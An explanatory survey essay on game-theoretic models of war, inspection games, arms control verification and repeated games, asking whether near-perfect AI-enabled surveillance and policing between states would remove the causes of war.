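# Game-theoretic models of war and peace under near-perfect surveillance and policing

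## Why rational actors fight, and what surveillance could change

Game-theoretic models of war and peace describe armed conflict as the outcome of choices by two or more actors, each of whom considers what the others will do. A few appeared around 1960, but most are much later. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, found almost none in the classic writings on nuclear strategy, despite the common belief that game theory shaped those writings. Most of the models are about states that see each other's preparations poorly and have no authority above them to keep order. Very advanced AI might change both conditions, which raises the question of whether war would end if somebody could see and respond to every hostile act.

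No single model explains why rational actors fight and how surveillance could change that, so the answer has to draw on several bodies of theory that developed largely separately: the bargaining theory of war, inspection games, repeated games, models of arms control and preventive war, and the theory of agents that can read each other's decision procedures. Monitoring is any means by which one actor learns what another does, owns or intends. Under perfect monitoring, every actor observes every past action of the others exactly and without delay, though this does not by itself reveal what they intend or will do next.

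### Some vocabulary

A game is a precise statement of who the players are, what each can do, what each knows, and what each gets from every combination of choices. A player's payoff is a number that ranks outcomes by that player's own preferences. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. A threat is credible if the player who made it would want to carry it out when the moment came. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the present value of a payoff of 1 that arrives one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 now and in every later period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

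In a game model, by definition, each player takes the other's view of the conflict into account when choosing what to do. The players don't have to be states, and they don't have to be calm. O'Neill points out that in an early model of surprise attack by the economist Thomas Schelling, each side worries that the other will attack irrationally.

### The bargaining range

The modern theory usually starts with Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which addresses why rational actors go to war when both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division of the spoils a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand.

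Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, say a territory, and let x be the share that goes to A. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them cA and cB, in the same units as the prize. A's expected payoff from war is p − cA, and B's is 1 − p − cB. A prefers a peaceful split if x is above p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is above 1 − p − cB, or equivalently if x is below p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any split between p − cA and p + cB to war, and this interval is called the bargaining range.

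With p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.15, war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B, so both prefer a settlement that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75. If A gets 0.65, it is 0.15 better off than in a war and B is 0.10 better off. The width of the range is cA + cB, here 0.25, whatever the balance of power.

This means that some explanations of war are incomplete. Suppose the status quo gives A only 0.40, and A would rather fight than accept that. B would rather hand over another 0.15 than fight, so A's preference for war over the status quo explains why they would renegotiate, but not why they would fight. The absence of a world government doesn't explain war either, unless someone shows how it prevents the two from reaching a deal.

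Fearon's argument requires three assumptions: A has some true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the prize can be split finely enough for some division to fall inside the bargaining range.

### Why bargaining still fails

Private information is the obstacle that surveillance affects most directly. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than the other does, and each has a reason to misrepresent them because looking stronger or more willing to fight gets it a better deal.

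In the simplest version, A makes a demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose p is still 0.6 and cA is still 0.1, but A knows only that B's cost of war, cB, is between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. B will fight any demand x for which cB is less than x − p. A can guarantee peace by demanding 0.60. If it demands 0.70 instead, B fights one time in three, but A's expected payoff rises to (2/3)(0.70) + (1/3)(0.50), or about 0.63. So A rationally accepts a one-in-three chance of a war that both would rather avoid. If A could see cB, it would demand exactly p + cB, which B would just be willing to accept, and there would be no war.

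Transparency ends the war in this example, but it leaves B worse off. B can expect about 0.32 on average when its costs are hidden and gets 0.25 when they are visible, so it would have good reason to resist transparency.

Talking does not solve the problem. If B loses nothing by making an announcement, it will announce whatever draws the smallest demand, so A learns nothing from it. (Fearon proves this only for equilibria in which A does not choose its demand at random.) In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Signals such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but they convince because they carry a risk of war that would make a bluffer hesitate.

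Whether a bargaining procedure can guarantee peace depends on what is hidden. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal literature, separates private information about preferences, such as how much a side dislikes fighting, from private information about military strength. If both sides know the balance of power and only preferences are hidden, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, and every type of player will accept it. The war in the example above happens because A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and a better procedure would avoid it. If strength itself is hidden, no procedure can guarantee peace. Strong players will fight unless they get large shares, so weak players will claim to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war.

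Commitment problems are a different kind of obstacle, in which a peaceful deal would benefit both sides but at least one would later have reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Repeated dealings do not help, because a betrayed gunslinger may not survive to retaliate.

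In the model, let pf be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A peaceful split must now leave neither side better off striking first, so the range shrinks to between pf − cA and ps + cB. Suppose pf = 0.75 and ps = 0.45, with the same costs as before. A will strike unless it gets at least 0.65, and B will strike unless A gets no more than 0.60. No split satisfies both, even though both sides know every number. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to eliminate the range; he thinks they more often narrow it, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

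Commitment also fails when a foreseeable power shift will let one side demand more later, and when the thing in dispute would strengthen whoever gets it. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

The last obstacle on Fearon's list is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. He finds this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing, since side payments, alternation or a lottery can usually create a compromise. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. Two claimants could toss a coin for the throne, but the loser may not respect the result.

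War can also break out when both sides have full information. In a family of models that Baliga and Sjöström review, each side tries to gain an advantage by making an irreversible move, such as putting troops into contested land. Each attempt succeeds with probability q. If both succeed, the two sides are stuck in incompatible positions and they fight. When an attempt takes few resources, both sides make one, and war breaks out with probability q², or 9 per cent at q = 0.3. Because both sides move at the same time, monitoring that detects moves only after they happen comes too late to prevent this.

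*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions for war are necessary but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which crises end in war. If hidden strength were a major cause of war, leaders ought to lower their estimates of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, but Fearon concedes that he knows of no clear case in which they did. He suspects that leaders often disagree about relative power because they reason differently from similar facts. If so, the additional facts that surveillance provides would not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

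*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two main causes of war to a race between states to build superintelligence, and argues that commitment problems are the greater danger.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Monitoring is supposed to remove uncertainty, but that term is too broad. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three kinds in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. Mistrust is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is imperfect observation of the adversary's actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived, or about how much it currently trusts you.

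Their basic model has two players who can each be restrained or hostile. A normal player gets 1 if both show restraint, 0 if both are hostile, g if it attacks a restrained opponent, and −l if it shows restraint and is attacked. Since g is below 1, normal players prefer peace, but each fears the other may be a bad type who always attacks. If both move at once, peace is possible only if both put the chance of facing a bad type at or below 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)). With g = 0.5 and l = 1, that threshold is one third. If either player's estimate is higher, two normal players will fight even though both want peace and neither has misjudged the situation.

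Suppose one player moves first, and the other observes that move through a sensor that reports restraint as hostility with probability π. The observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the first player is bad. If the sensor errs one time in ten, a single alarm raises that figure to about 53 per cent. If it errs one time in a hundred, an alarm raises it to about 92 per cent. Better sensors produce fewer false alarms, but observers believe the remaining ones more firmly. Both figures are above the one-third threshold, so the observer answers either alarm with hostility. Near-perfect surveillance therefore differs in kind from perfect surveillance, under which restraint would never set off an alarm.

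When the game repeats, players can misunderstand each other. If both players can see how the sensor read each move, two normal players eventually settle into peace with probability 1, because a player who knows that its own act set off a false alarm can excuse the response. If only the observer knows what the sensor reported, and errors are rare enough, one mistake in the first round can leave two normal players fighting forever. The first player sees hostility, does not know that its own act triggered it, and concludes that the other is probably bad. In a variant where each generation remembers only the latest move, conflict comes and goes in cycles. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the long-run share of time spent in conflict in this variant stays above zero even as errors become extremely rare, because each error does more damage to trust.

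The model's players care only about the current round, which is a strong assumption. Still, the results suggest that accurate sensors are only part of what is needed. Monitoring actions removes misperception, but removing misunderstanding requires a shared record of what each side's instruments registered. Mistrust is harder to remove, because a patient aggressor could behave well while it was weak. In the model, one correctly observed act of restraint is enough to show that a player is not the bad type, but only because the bad type always attacks.

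### Four powers in one phrase

Superintelligent policing means using AI systems to detect hostile acts and intervene against them far better than any human organisation can. The term covers at least four distinct powers, which affect different parts of the models above.

Seeing what others have done removes misperception of their actions and lets an actor punish acts that would otherwise go unnoticed. It does not reveal who would win a war or what either side would give up to avoid one, and it is little use to an actor who detects an attack only as it lands.

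Seeing capabilities means knowing what weapons and forces the other side has and how well they work. This gives both sides the same estimate of p. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon counts this disagreement as a major cause of the war. Japan could not correct it by explaining how it planned to win, because doing so might have lost it the advantage of striking first.

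Reading intentions or decision procedures would reveal resolve (the hidden cB in the earlier example), which counting missiles cannot do, and would directly address mistrust. But the players in Fearon's commitment problems already understand each other's motives perfectly and still cannot make a deal hold. Knowing that B sincerely means to keep a promise today helps little if B will have reason to break it next year and is free to do so. Reading B's decision procedure helps more if B is also bound to follow it.

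Physical intervention changes the payoffs themselves. In the first-strike example, interceptors that cut A's chance of winning by surprise from 0.75 to 0.62 would make peaceful splits possible again, with A's share between 0.52 and 0.60. What the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls preventive policing also changes the payoffs, because it stops an attack before it does harm. The terms of peace depend heavily on who can block attacks. If only A can, and this raises A's chance of winning, p, from 0.6 to 0.9, peaceful splits still exist at the old costs, but B's share can be at most 0.20. If blocking also greatly lowers A's cost of war, the range of peaceful splits narrows too.

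Formal models mostly vary these powers one at a time. Inspection games vary the chance of catching a violation, and repeated games vary how quickly and accurately players see past moves. Models of arms control account for what an inspection gives away about capabilities, and in models of program equilibrium, each player can read the other's decision rule before acting.

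## Inspection and punishment: how the chance of being caught deters

A state that wants to break an arms treaty must weigh the gain against the chance of being caught. Suppose it gains d if the violation goes undetected, loses b if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it complies. If the detection probability is h, cheating is worth (1 − h)d − hb on average. This is zero or less when h is at least d/(b + d), and the state then has no reason to cheat. With d = 3 and b = 9, the threshold is 3/12, or 0.25, so catching one violation in four is enough to deter the state.

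By the same formula, the penalty needed at detection probability h is d(1 − h)/h. With d = 3, a 50 per cent chance of detection requires a penalty of 3, and a 5 per cent chance requires a penalty of 57. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this trade-off in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one, so a society can save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more harshly. When surveillance is very cheap, it is better to catch more people and punish them less. At h = 0.99, a penalty of about 0.03 is enough. This matters between states because they find it hard to impose large penalties on each other.

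This assumes that a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it. If they catch it too late to take the gain away, the penalty times h must be at least d, so even certain detection deters only if the penalty is at least 3. This is one reason timing matters in nuclear safeguards. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's aim of deterring violations "by the risk of early detection".

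### When the inspector chooses too

So far h has been a fixed number. The traditional economic theory of punishment also treats it as fixed, because the theory assumes that the authority can commit fully to a policy, as Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) point out in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. But inspections take money and staff, so an inspector who expects compliance would rather not inspect.

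An inspection game models both choices. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) stresses that inspectors have limited resources and must use them strategically, since the other side will plan any violation around the inspections. Suppose that an inspection always detects a violation. Inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by 1, and finding a violation averts a harm of 10. The payoffs are as follows, with the inspector's first.

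| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −1, −9 |
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 3 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the state complies if it is always inspected, which makes inspecting wasteful, and violates if it is never inspected, which makes inspecting worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The state is indifferent when the inspector inspects 25 per cent of the time, which is the deterrence threshold again. Finding a violation is worth 10 to the inspector and an inspection costs 1, so the inspector is indifferent when the state violates 10 per cent of the time. In general, the inspection rate is d/(b + d) and the violation rate is c/v, where c is the cost of an inspection and v is the value of finding a violation.

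O'Neill's survey describes British convoy officers in Malaya who chose their defensive formation against insurgents at random every day. One officer hid a piece of grass in a fist, a comrade picked a hand, and the result decided which formation the convoy would use.

Oddly, each side's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs. Suppose the penalty triples, from 9 to 27. The inspector now inspects only 10 per cent of the time, which is enough to keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state still cheats 10 per cent of the time, because the inspector's costs and benefits have not changed. Undetected violations therefore rise from 7.5 to 9 per cent of occasions. The inspector saves money on inspections but loses the same amount through the extra violations it misses, so its average payoff stays at −1.

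Cheaper inspection reduces cheating. If an inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1, the cheating rate falls to 5 per cent, and at a cost of 0.1 it falls to 1 per cent. Surveillance technology helps in this game by making inspection worthwhile even when a violation is unlikely.

Better instruments have a similar effect. Suppose an inspection finds only half of all violations. The inspector must then inspect 50 per cent of the time to keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying, and the state cheats 20 per cent of the time. With perfect instruments, both rates halve. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived a similar result from a richer model, in which inspectors use verification technology less often as it improves. He listed this among several "paradoxes of information". In the simple game, at least, cheating also falls.

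### Spending a quota of inspections

When a treaty limits the number of inspections, an inspector who uses one on a suspicious event has fewer left to deter later violations. Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled in the early 1960s because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to O'Neill, worries about both compliance and espionage gave governments a reason to get the most deterrence out of each visit, and several mathematicians worked on how to do so.

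In Melvin Dresher's 1962 model, the inspector has m inspections to spread over n occasions, and the other side can count the inspections as they happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extended the model and solved it for any number of violations. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Here b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from a successful violation, and S(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i)·b^(m−i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. The inspector should inspect on the current occasion with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m).

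With two occasions, one inspection and b = 1, S(1, 0) is 1 and S(2, 1) is 3, so the inspector should inspect the first occasion with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the visit for the second. The inspector should wait more often than not because using the visit first leaves the second occasion unguarded. The state can expect to gain a third of what a successful violation is worth.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what was at stake in the test-ban talks. Suppose ten suspicious tremors occur in a year, a visit always reveals a test, and b is still 1. The expected gain from planning one illegal test is C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m), which is 0.48 of the test's value against three inspections and 0.04 against seven. The negotiators had no agreed figures for the number of events or the penalty, but the fall is steep enough to suggest that the number of inspections mattered substantially.

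An inspector usually does not learn what happened on an occasion it skipped. Von Stengel found that the best inspection rate depends only on how many occasions and inspections remain, so this ignorance does not change the inspector's strategy. The result holds even if the inspected state plans several violations of different value, such as a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft provides enough for a bomb. If at least as many inspections as occasions remain, the inspector can cover every occasion and the state complies throughout.

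### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) also lets the inspector announce its random strategy before the game begins. The other side has already promised to comply, so it cannot respond by openly threatening to break that promise.

In the earlier example, suppose the inspector publicly commits to inspecting 26 per cent of the time. Cheating is now worth 0.74 × 3 − 0.26 × 9, or −0.12, so the state complies. Cheating falls from 10 per cent to zero, although the inspection rate has barely changed. The inspector loses an average of 0.26 to inspections and nothing to violations, compared with an average loss of 1 without the commitment. In the game with a quota, von Stengel found that an inspector that can commit should announce the same random schedule it would have used without commitment, and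 that the other side then behaves legally for as long as any inspections remain.

Commitment also makes Becker's trade of harsher punishment for fewer inspections work again. If the penalty rises from 9 to 27, the inspector can announce a rate just above 10 per cent, still prevent all cheating, and keep the savings. In the simple game, harsher punishment helps an authority only if it can commit to an inspection rate.

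*Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on such announcements, notes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. This fits the model with commitment better than the one without, though many of those parties may never have wanted to cheat. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) argues that, under reasonable assumptions, announced procedures lead to legal behaviour even when false alarms are possible.

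But the inspector has a reason to break its promise. Once the state complies, every inspection finds nothing and lowers the inspector's payoff by 1. If the inspector can skip inspections without anyone noticing, the state should expect it to, and they return to the game in which the state cheats 10 per cent of the time. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, raised a related objection about accusations. A government that committed itself to accuse whenever the evidence passed some level would sometimes have to accuse a state it believed innocent, and wreck a treaty it wanted to keep. He thought modellers should not assume such commitments unless they could identify something in politics that would enforce them.

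A separate inspectorate with its own budget and a schedule written into the treaty might make a promise to inspect credible. Permanently installed sensors might do this better, since most of their cost is upfront and the inspector saves little by switching them off. Neither would force a government to act on the findings.

### When the evidence is a matter of degree

In the models so far, an inspection either finds a violation or does not. Intelligence about a real treaty partner is often less clear. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, described a rating system in which a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence". O'Neill pointed out that anyone can reach 100 per cent by declaring a violation every time. Judging a test therefore requires at least two numbers, the chance that it flags a real violation and the chance that it flags a complying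 state.

In O'Neill's model, the observer sees the result of a test and decides whether to accuse the other side. The observer gets 1 for making no accusation when the other side complies, 0 for making an accusation, right or wrong, and −1 for missing a violation. The other side gets 0 for complying and −1 for cheating and getting caught. Successful cheating is worth some amount between 0 and 1 that only the other side knows. O'Neill compared two tests, the second better in both respects.

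| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of flagging a state that complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of guilt after a flag | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of guilt after no flag | 50% | 3% |

The improved test cuts cheating by more than three quarters. Yet a flag from it leaves the observer less sure of a violation than a flag from the old test did, and the observer now thinks a violation is only as likely as not. This is because the observer knows that the other side is aware of the better test, and so finds it harder to believe that it cheated. After a flag, the observer is now indifferent between accusing and staying silent, whereas accusing was clearly the better choice under the old test.

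In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, by contrast, a more accurate sensor made each alarm more convincing. The observer there started with a fixed 10 per cent suspicion of the other side, whereas in O'Neill's model the starting suspicion falls as the test improves. Which effect dominates depends on how much the other side changes its behaviour in response to surveillance.

The observer is better off with the improved test despite the ambiguity. (Under O'Neill's assumptions, the observer's average payoff rises from about 0 to about 0.77. The paper gives these payoffs as 0.73 and 0.89 instead, apparently because O'Neill counted missed violations as gains.) O'Neill was criticizing the Reagan administration, whose officials wanted verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible. He thought they were judging a verification system by how certain it would make them feel rather than by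 whether it would prevent violations and false accusations.

A better test can also increase cheating, though the effect in his example is small. The original test flags 44 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of compliant behaviour, and the improved one flags 46 and 10 per cent. Cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent. The new test is especially good for avoiding false accusations, so the observer becomes more cautious. The observer's chance of accusing an innocent state falls from about 24 to 10 per cent, but its chance of accusing a guilty one also falls by half a percentage point, so the other side takes slightly more risks.

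In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the ocean near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear test. Some commentators doubted that it was one because the sea there was so rough, though a state that wanted to hide a test might choose an unlikely place for that very reason. O'Neill proved that in his model extra difficulty or expense always makes cheating less likely, and that the observer responds by demanding more evidence before it accuses. The same reasoning applies to a harsher penalty. The earlier result, in which harsher punishment left the cheating rate unchanged, therefore depends on the inspector having only two options. When evidence comes in degrees, the observer can adjust how much it requires, and the cheating rate can fall.

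Whether a better test always benefits the side that uses it is another matter. Baliga and colleagues show that more informative signals can leave a defender worse off if it cannot commit to how it will respond, and this can happen even with a single potential attacker. (Several suspects bring further problems of attribution.)

### Free and certain detection

If inspection costs the inspector nothing and never fails, the inspector can watch all the time, and the state complies because it knows it would lose 9 by cheating. In the simple game the cheating rate is c/v, so it falls to zero as c does. Inspection may still harm the inspected side. An article in War on the Rocks about AI agreements argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information.

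Even then the two sides could disagree about what counts as a violation. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve actual or likely Soviet violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that supported such agreements, answered each one. O'Neill examined both documents and found that six of the disputes were about facts, such as the size of underground explosions. Two were mainly about the wording of a treaty, two were about both, and two were about neither. Perfect monitoring would have settled the six factual disputes, but it might also have started new ones, since a government that sees finer details can find more to object to.

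The larger assumption is that punishment follows automatically from detection. If the other side instead punishes a detected violation with probability r, and otherwise lets the violator keep its gain, cheating is worth 3 − 12hr, because the violator gains 3 and then loses 12 if it is punished. Deterrence now requires hr to be at least 0.25, where previously h alone had to reach that level. Perfect monitoring raises h to 1 but does not change r. If the chance of punishment after a proven violation is only 20 per cent, hr cannot exceed 0.2, so even perfect monitoring will not deter a state facing these payoffs.

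The value of r depends on whether the threat of punishment is credible. In the simplest game models, a threat is either credible or not, but O'Neill's survey also describes his own model, in which the chance of retaliation rises with the harm done and falls with what the retaliator would lose by retaliating.

In the bargaining model, a lack of credible punishment protects a strong violator. In the earlier example, where war was worth 0.25 of the disputed prize to B, suppose A and B have agreed that A gets 0.65, but A takes 0.72. B can see exactly what A has done, but it still has 0.28, which is more than it would get from a war. If war is the only punishment available to B, it will do nothing, and A knows this, so A can safely take up to 0.75. If A's chance of winning a war were 0.8 instead of 0.6, it could take up to 0.95.

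B might have milder punishments, such as economic sanctions or building up its own forces, but threatening them is credible only if B prefers using them to doing nothing. Under the same treaty and surveillance, a strong violator may not face the real deterrent that a weak one does.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) compared four cases of arms control violations, including North Korea's, that nobody now disputes. The violators found ways to resist penalties, and their contests with enforcers went on for years. These cases show that most of the work of enforcement may remain after a violation is established. They cannot show how often enforcement fails, because the institute chose cases with undisputed violations and long histories.

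Some violations also make the violator harder to punish. Suppose a state secretly building a nuclear weapon faces an 80 per cent chance of punishment if others detect the programme early, but only a 10 per cent chance once it has a working bomb. With the payoffs above, early detection deters if its probability is at least 0.25/0.8, or about 31 per cent. Late detection cannot deter even if it is certain, because a 10 per cent chance of punishment is below the 25 per cent that deterrence requires. Surveillance that revealed every weapon on the day it was finished would therefore be less useful against this state than a system that detected only one programme in three, but did so early.

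## Repeated restraint under perfect, delayed and noisy observation

A state that catches a rival breaking an arms agreement may find that war is not worth fighting and that sanctions will not hurt enough. If both sides have refrained from building a weapon, each can still threaten to answer a violation by building it too, which requires no outside enforcer. Repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to what happened before, show when this threat is enough to deter violations.

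Suppose two states choose in every period between restraint and arming. The payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the states chose only once, both would arm, because each does better by arming whatever the other does. Each would get 1, when they could have had 3 each if neither armed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

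Suppose the game repeats with no known end, monitoring is perfect, and each state shows restraint until somebody arms, then arms forever. Restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A state that arms first gets 5 once and 1 in every later period, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and arming is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and arming is worth about 5.7, so the state arms.

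The threat is credible because a state that expects its rival to arm does better by arming too. But both states lose 2 in every period of punishment, so after a violation both would gain by forgiving it and starting again. A state that expected quick forgiveness would have less reason to refrain from arming.

It also matters that the relationship has no known end. In a known final period, neither state has any future cooperation to lose, so both arm. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the period before, and restraint unravels back to the start. A foreseeable power shift can undermine restraint in a similar way. If the relationship might end at any time, δ must include the chance that it continues. A state that values next year at 95 per cent of this year, but sees a one-in-five chance that the relationship will be over by then, has an effective δ of 0.76.

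### How late is too late

If the other side notices arming only after L periods, the violator collects 5 in each of them before its payoff drops to 1. Restraint then requires δ^L to be at least 0.5. Faster detection therefore reduces the patience needed for restraint, since δ must be at least about 0.94 when L = 12 but only about 0.84 when L = 4.

If the other side detects each period's arming with probability h and never raises a false alarm, restraint holds when h is at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9 this threshold is only 11 per cent, because a violator risks the whole future relationship every time it cheats.

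These conditions look too easy to meet. A state with δ = 0.9 per year would show restraint even if its rival took six years to notice a violation, and six years of secret arming could decide a war. The game leaves this danger out because the violator's payoff is 5 in the sixth year, as in the first, and it never uses the weapons it has built. Fearon (2011) makes this objection to the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Arming and Arms Races*. Arms accumulate and states can attack with them, so the situation changes from one period to the next.

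In his own model, each state decides in every period whether to build a unit of arms, sees what the other has built, and decides whether to attack. The detection lag appears as "breakout", the amount a state can build before its rival can react. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. With m = 1.5, both states build three units and stop. If they stopped at two units each, a state that secretly built a third would have enough to win. At three units each, secretly building a fourth gives a ratio of only 4 to 3, which is too low. If slower detection made each unit four times as large, the two sides would stop at the equivalent of twelve of the original units, so good monitoring lets rivals feel safe with fewer weapons, although they still need some.

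Reaching a stable level of arms can also be so expensive that the states prefer to fight at once. In one of Fearon's examples, where arms give a large advantage in war, stability requires each state to have six units of arms. Two states that start with three or fewer would rather fight at even odds than pay for the additional units. Faster detection makes this less likely because it lowers the amount each side has to build. The model is still a draft and assumes fully informed players, but it gives a better reason to care about detection lag than the condition on δ^L does.

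### Peace as one possible outcome

The arms game has many equilibria besides mutual restraint. A state that always arms gets at least 1 per period whatever its rival does. Roughly, under the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than they can secure alone. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the theorem always holds for two players who discount the future.

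Some of these outcomes are bad for one or both sides. For example, A could arm every second period while B never arms, with both expecting permanent arming if either deviates. A then averages about 4 and B about 1.5. At δ = 0.9 neither gains by deviating, and B accepts the pattern because permanent arming would give it only 1. Perfect monitoring helps to sustain this pattern just as it would sustain mutual restraint. Permanent arming by both sides is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

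The theorem therefore shows only that peace is possible. Surveillance lets each side react to the other's conduct, but something else, such as a treaty or a precedent, must lead both to expect restraint rather than one of the alternatives.

These possibilities can survive noisy observation. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) extends the result to players who see only an imperfect public signal of everyone's actions. Its central condition is that violations by different players must change the probabilities of the signals in different ways. Players can then punish whoever was probably responsible instead of everyone.

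### When more information hurts

Under noisy observation, both states might receive a report after every period. The report raises a flag 90 per cent of the time if somebody armed and 10 per cent of the time if nobody did, and it does not show who was responsible. If the states resume arming forever after any flag, a false alarm soon ends the peace, and at δ = 0.95 their average payoff is only about 1.7 per period. They do better if they hold a lottery after each flag and resume arming forever with a probability of about 7.5 per cent, which is just enough to deter cheating. Their average payoff is then 2.75.

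In general, the average under such a lottery is 3 − 2/(k − 1), where 2 is the gain from cheating and k is the ratio of true to false flags, which is 9 here. If the report improves to 99 per cent true flags and 1 per cent false ones, k is 99 and the average rises to about 2.98.

Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that a more informative signal enlarges the set of payoffs that players can sustain with strategies that do not randomise. One signal is more informative than another, in the sense of the statistician David Blackwell, if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. Players lose nothing from having the more informative signal, because they can always add noise to it and behave as they would have with the worse one, and they may be able to punish more accurately.

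This carries over to arms restraint if both sides see the same evidence, for example from treaty sensors that report to everyone. It does not carry over directly to national intelligence, which each side keeps secret. If A is certain that B is showing restraint, A must regard any alarm from its own sources as false, and punishing B would only start a conflict that B does not expect. A therefore ignores the alarm, but then B can cheat without being punished. Randomised strategies can sustain some cooperation, but they are much harder to analyse. Kandori (2002), in *Introduction to repeated games with private monitoring*, attributes the difficulty to the players' lack of common information.

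Faster reporting can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and a shorter reporting lag. Under perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but shorter periods and shorter lags always hurt it when the interest rate is already low.

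Delay can help if the states receive the 90 per cent report only every second period, with both results at once. They then hold a lottery only if both results are flags, which happens by accident 1 per cent of the time. A state that cheats in one of the periods raises that figure to 9 per cent. At δ = 0.95, a 74 per cent chance of resuming arming after a double flag is enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff rises from 2.75 to about 2.87. The same threat deters cheating in both periods, so there are fewer mistaken punishments. Prompt reports would remove this gain, because if the first period's result came back clean, both states would know that no punishment could follow and would arm freely in the second.

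Delaying reports helps little under near-perfect surveillance of weapons. Delay reduces mistaken punishments, but with 990 true flags for every false one, these lower the average payoff by only about 0.002. Satellites also usually show whose factory is growing, so the victim can punish the violator without both sides sharing the blame. And a breakout can continue while a report is delayed. Delay is more useful where evidence is ambiguous and weapons take a long time to matter, because inspectors might then do better to gather several readings before reporting any.

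Other information is harmful because it shows when cheating would be most profitable. Several real cartels worked to keep each firm's prices and sales private from the other members, although economists usually assume that firms in a price-fixing cartel want to see them. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains that better information can help a firm find a more profitable way to cheat. It gives conditions under which privacy is best for cartels whose members each keep to a home market.

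Suppose that attacking a rival gains a state 6 when the rival is vulnerable and 2 when it is not, that the two cases are equally likely, and that an attack destroys future cooperation worth 5. A state that cannot tell whether the rival is vulnerable expects to gain 4 from attacking, which is less than the 5 it would lose, so it refrains. If it can tell, it attacks as soon as the rival is vulnerable, because the gain is then 6.

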